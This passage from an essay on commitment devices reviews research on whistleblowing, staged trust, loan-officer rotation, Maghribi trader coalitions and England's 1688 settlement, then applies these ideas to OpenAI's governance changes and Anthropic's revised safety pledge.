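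It is hard to predict who will report wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report it than to whether they had done so. An employer who surveys staff on whether they would report fraud should therefore expect fewer reports than the answers suggest.

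One reason is the risk to the person who reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, more than the stock-market regulator or the companies' auditors did. In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee's name became public, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities. That figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary report, because such a study leaves out employees whose bosses thank them and fix the problem. Still, the risk is serious for anyone thinking of exposing a major fraud by a large employer.

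The person who reports bears most of this burden, while the benefit goes mainly to shareholders, customers or taxpayers. Javanese villagers had the same reason not to measure the gravel. American law partly solves the problem for frauds against the government by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such rewards are often available, and 14 per cent in industries where they weren't available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. In ACFE's report, only 14 per cent of the defrauded organisations offered rewards of their own.

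## Can an agent be bound in advance by rules and structure?

A rule binds an agent only if somebody else can enforce it and will still want to when the time comes. Merchants, governments and companies have tried to make their promises of good conduct believable with a *commitment device*, an arrangement that prevents whoever sets it up from breaking their word later, or penalizes them for doing so. A bond that an official forfeits for taking bribes is a simple example. Other designs gradually increase how much is at risk, split authority, spread news of breaches or put legal limits on the strongest party. OpenAI and Anthropic both made structural promises about AI safety, and both later changed them.

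### Raising the stakes in steps

The teacher could give a new adviser $5,000 to invest and add more each year he acts honestly, instead of handing over all $200,000 at once. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners decide together how much to put at stake, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. Watson showed that starting small is the only outcome that meets a strict condition on renegotiation. In related work, two trustworthy partners can build up cooperation no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

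Starting small works by tempting impatient opportunists to betray while little is at stake. Leaving aside his fees, suppose an opportunist can steal the whole sum he manages, but only once. If the teacher doubles the sum every year, the opportunist can take $5,000 now or $10,000 next year. He waits if *δ*, the weight he puts on next year's money relative to this year's, is above ½, or above 1/*g* if the sum grows by a factor of *g* each year.

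| Growth each year | Years to get from $5,000 to $200,000 | Opportunists who steal at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3 | *δ* below 0.25 |
| Double | 6 | *δ* below 0.5 |
| 25 per cent | 17 | *δ* below 0.8 |
| 10 per cent | 39 | *δ* below 0.91 |

A slow schedule exposes more opportunists, but few clients can wait 39 years. Suppose 20 advisers in 100 are opportunists, half with a *δ* of 0.4 and half with a *δ* of 0.9, and every client doubles the sum each year. The ten impatient opportunists steal $5,000 each in the first year, while the ten patient ones wait and steal $200,000 each. The total loss falls from $4 million to about $2 million, but the schedule doesn't stop the patient opportunists from stealing when the sum is largest.

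Watson found that stakes rise and types separate faster when both partners are unsure of each other than when only one is, probably because an opportunist who waits risks the other side betraying him first. If an adviser with a *δ* of 0.9 thinks the relationship has an even chance of ending within a year, his effective *δ* is 0.45, and he takes the $5,000. The teacher can get some of this effect by not telling her adviser whether or when she will give him more.

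### Divided authority and rotation

An opportunist gains less from being patient if someone else will soon take over his work and see what he did. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) tested this in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, using a commercial bank that regularly moved borrowers from one loan officer to another. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower reported more accurately and passed on more bad news.

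An earlier version, by Hertzberg and colleagues (2008), describes the bank's business in Argentina, where 100 officers dealt with 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and graded its risk every month from 1, the safest, to 5. A bad grade therefore reflected badly on the officer's own lending. The bank recommended that no officer handle a firm for more than three years, so officers could tell roughly when each firm would pass to someone else.

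Hertzberg and colleagues compared the officers' grades with those that other banks gave the same firms. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, firms graded 2 were no more likely to default than firms graded 1, after allowing for the other banks' grades. At the end of the third year, with a handover imminent, the difference was 28 percentage points. The grades also became more accurate where the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the threat of a successor was enough to improve them. Grades from a computer program that officers couldn't influence showed no such pattern.

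Officers had good reason to hide bad news, because those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15 per cent fewer firms. But if a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as great. On those figures, ignoring the chance that the firm recovers, an officer does better to report the problem once the chance of exposure passes a threshold that lies between a quarter and a half. The successor had no reason to keep quiet, because reporting bad news in the first six months didn't hurt their career.

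Rotation can also make things worse. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied an Indian bank that moved its officers after about three years. Its crop loans ran for exactly 12 months with no payments in between, and the farmers had no accounts or tax records. An officer near the end of a posting therefore approved loans that would fall due under somebody else. Loans made in the last six months of an expected posting were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans made in the last month were 22 per cent more likely.

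Bhowal and colleagues blame shirking. If a loan goes bad, the bank can't tell whether the first officer chose the farmer carelessly or the second neglected him. Loans also did worse when an officer was overdue for a move, which suggests that officers took less care over loans they expected to leave behind. But officers near the end of a posting were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, because a successor could find the default on file. Rotation therefore seems to discourage only misconduct that a successor can prove.

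The other way to divide authority is to put two people in charge. Bradley Hendricks, Travis Howell and David Welsh used data on 504 public companies and surveys of 217 start-up founders. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Every founder needs a second-in-command. Here's why*, public companies led by their founders had higher rates of fraud, corruption and other harmful behaviour, but the risk was lower when the founder worked alongside a strong president or chief operating officer who wasn't a founder. A deputy sees decisions as they happen, whereas a board meets occasionally and mostly sees what the chief executive presents.

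The researchers didn't assign deputies at random, and a founder who accepts a strong deputy is probably more careful to begin with. Who chooses the deputy also matters. If one executive in ten is an opportunist and a board picks two independently, the chance that both are opportunists is one in 100. If the first picks the second, the chance could be close to one in ten. A deputy will find it hard to say no to a founder who can dismiss them at will.

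### Enforcement by a community

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who worked across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders controlled this cheating by forming a coalition. Members hired only each other, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. If a known cheat later traded on his own account, his agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

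In Greif's model, merchants punish a cheat out of self-interest. An agent with a good reputation risks all his future work by stealing, while a known cheat has much less to lose. Merchants would therefore have to pay the cheat more to keep him honest, so they prefer to hire someone else.

Suppose an agent can steal 60 dinars and earns 3 dinars a year more from each merchant than he could earn elsewhere. With a *δ* of 0.9, losing one merchant costs him 27 dinars, so a merchant acting alone can't deter him. If he works for five merchants and all of them drop him, he loses 135. If only the victim and one other hear of the theft in time, he loses 54, which is less than he stole.

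News did travel. Faille, in a review of Greif's later book, describes a letter from Sumhun ben Da'ud, a trader staying in Sicily, to Joseph ben 'Awkel in Fustat. Joseph hadn't paid two of Sumhun's creditors as Sumhun had asked, and the creditors' letters of complaint had "reached everyone". If Sumhun's account is true, the news spread fast but was unfair to him, because the missed payments were Joseph's fault.

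Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's account. They argued that the traders made considerable use of Jewish and Muslim courts, drew up formal partnerships and did business with outsiders. In their view, none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed.

Much of the argument concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped working with Abūn after a rumour that he had embezzled a Maghribi trader's money. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the accusation came up in court, that it involved robbing the government, and that the traders who reprimanded him were 315 miles away, closer than Sicily.

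Greif (2012) pointed out in his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which meant any place where people gathered. He argued that Abūn had only feared what would happen if rumours reached the government. Greif also said he had never denied that the traders used courts. He counted only four legal disputes over agents in the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cited for them, and one case appeared 13 times in 16 of their footnotes.

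Greif seems to have the stronger case about Abūn, whose letter complains that nobody had suffered as much rejection as he had. But the published *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements, though it denies that this network was exclusive or had a clear membership. Both sides therefore accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about how many people joined in the punishment and how much the courts added. The evidence is a few hundred letters and other papers that survived in a synagogue storeroom, too little to show how often cheats went unpunished.

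Whoever is right, Abūn's case also shows that a community can ruin an innocent agent as easily as a guilty one. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates. A community can also fail to punish anyone, as when American financial firms hire advisers whose misconduct is on public record.

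### A constitution that limits the strong party

Courts and reputation offer less protection against a king, who may control the courts and have no equal to trade with. England's Stuart kings raised money by forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained firm control of taxation, and the Crown could no longer suspend laws on its own authority.

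North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the new institutions let the government credibly commit to respecting property rights. As PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* explains, a rule has very different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. The limits could therefore benefit the government itself, because people lend more readily to a borrower who can't cheat them.

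*1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* reports that the national debt grew from £1 million in 1688 to £78 million in 1750, while the interest rate on government bonds fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739. If 3 per cent was the rate for a risk-free borrower, and lenders would have lost everything in a default, then lenders who charged 14 per cent saw about a one in ten chance of default each year.

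Later evidence weakens this reading. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Interest rates in London had also fallen to about 4 per cent by 1680, before the reforms. The constitution therefore can't explain all of the long fall in rates after 1693.

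*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports the further criticism that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and answers it by pointing to a different set of constitutional changes. The revolution may well have mattered, but lenders apparently needed decades of good conduct by the government before they fully trusted it.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, explains how limits on a government can fail even when everyone obeys them. Giving several groups a veto makes a government's promises more credible only when political interests are divided in certain ways. Suppose landowners pay the taxes that service the government's debt, and merchants and bankers own it. If landowners hold every veto, they can all agree to default.

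### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, its board had a duty to put the safety of humanity above the company's success, or even its survival. If the chief executive proved unreliable, the board could fire him. On paper this was a strong safeguard, since the board members had no shares to protect.

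In 2019 the organisation created a company that could take investors' money, saying it needed far more than donors would give. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Such a cap takes nothing from investors until profits are enormous, so the promise was easy to make and to keep for years.

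On 17 November 2023, the board used its main power and removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave the public few details. The New Yorker reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, had written memos about Altman, and that two other members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, took them as confirmation that he could not be trusted.

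More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Within five days Altman was back in charge, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. A law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

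Whoever was right about Altman, the board could dismiss him but couldn't make the dismissal last. Employees could take their skills elsewhere and investors could take their money, and the employees owned stakes whose value depended on the company. Insisting on the dismissal would have destroyed much of what the board was supposed to control. Its members had a duty to accept even that, but it is hard to threaten such destruction when nearly everyone else expects you to back down.

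At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees and charities objected, and so did Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law there, the company said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring in October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. It also ended the cap on investors' returns.

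OpenAI says this gives the foundation vast resources and preserves its mission. Critics say the public lost its claim to the largest profits, and that the foundation's control means little when nearly the same people sit on both boards. The two attorneys general obtained written commitments, including one that directors consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. The attorneys general have no shares or jobs at OpenAI to lose, which makes them the most independent enforcers in this history. But they have many other duties and limited means of judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

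### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The promise attracted people who wanted evidence that a developer would give up revenue for safety.

Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can elect directors. The trust made the arrangement stronger than a press release, but under the policy it could only advise on changes, not block them. This is the kind of rule North and Weingast warn about, since the party it restrained could revise it.

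Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe.

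Some former supporters of both companies call the companies' changes of course a betrayal. One wrote that almost anyone would have given in with billions of dollars at stake. Another replied that most people wouldn't, and that the leaders of such companies are unusual. If the first is right, replacing the leaders would achieve little and only outside enforcement would help. If the second is right, choosing leaders more carefully would also help.

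Under the new condition, Anthropic's policy calls for a pause when pausing would harm the company least. An opportunist would want this condition because it removes the promise to pause when keeping it would hurt. But a loyal developer who believed that pausing alone does no good would want it too. We can't tell from this decision which kind of developer Anthropic is, or from the company's explanation, since both kinds would give the same one.

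### Betrayal or honest revision?

Openly changing a promise before breaking it gives people a chance to protect themselves, so it is less like betrayal than quietly ignoring the promise. Both companies announced their main changes. But an announcement doesn't undo choices people already made in reliance on the promise, such as turning down a better-paid job in 2023 to work for a company that had promised to pause.

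It also matters whether the reason for the change is new. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and pausing while they were close behind was always going to put it at a disadvantage. Competition alone is therefore a weak reason for the change, although the speed of progress and the lack of matching pledges from others may have surprised the company. On the public evidence, the pledge was weaker than many readers supposed, and Anthropic's motive for dropping it remains uncertain. OpenAI's cap has a similar problem, because anyone could have foreseen in 2019 that future investors would prefer not to have one.

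Sincerity is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. Habryka (2019), in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, argues that people's opinions on important questions depend largely on whether their social and financial incentives reward accuracy. Someone who would lose a fortune by pausing may sincerely come to believe that pausing is pointless. One reader objected that reaching a powerful position usually requires some accurate beliefs, and Habryka softened a sentence that had compared powerful people with much less competent ones.

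Habryka defines integrity as acting on one's stated beliefs, and argues that it depends heavily on whom one is accountable to. A very large audience understands only simple principles, and an organisation that tries to satisfy "the public" tends to retreat behind a press office. A very small or like-minded group may not notice when one's actions depart from one's principles. He recommends being accountable to a fairly small group that examines one's actions closely, ideally in a way that outsiders can follow, and gives auditors and nonprofit boards as examples.

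Habryka also warns that punishing people for every change of mind encourages them to hold on to principles they no longer believe. A commenter replied that people can acceptably abandon a principle if they say so publicly, and that the problem is that they nearly always do it silently. The commenter compared this with Judaism, which discourages casual vows but has formal rituals for dissolving them. Habryka mostly agreed, but added that principles must last long enough for others to compare them with a person's actions.

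The sharpest criticism in the discussion was that Habryka had combined two kinds of consistency. Some people state what they really expect to happen and act on it without supervision. Others say what sounds acceptable, and accountability only makes them perform consistency while somebody is watching. The same critic thought frequent changes of principle can be a good sign in someone who is learning quickly, but are more suspicious when they predictably follow the person's circumstances. By that standard, a developer whose safety promises weaken each time they become expensive deserves less trust than one whose promises change in both directions.

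Another reader pointed out that people seldom choose the groups they answer to, such as families and colleagues. Companies often do choose who checks them. The factories in Gujarat, for example, chose and paid their own auditors, who gave them the false readings they wanted. A developer that follows Habryka's advice and picks a small group it trusts could end up with equally lenient judges.
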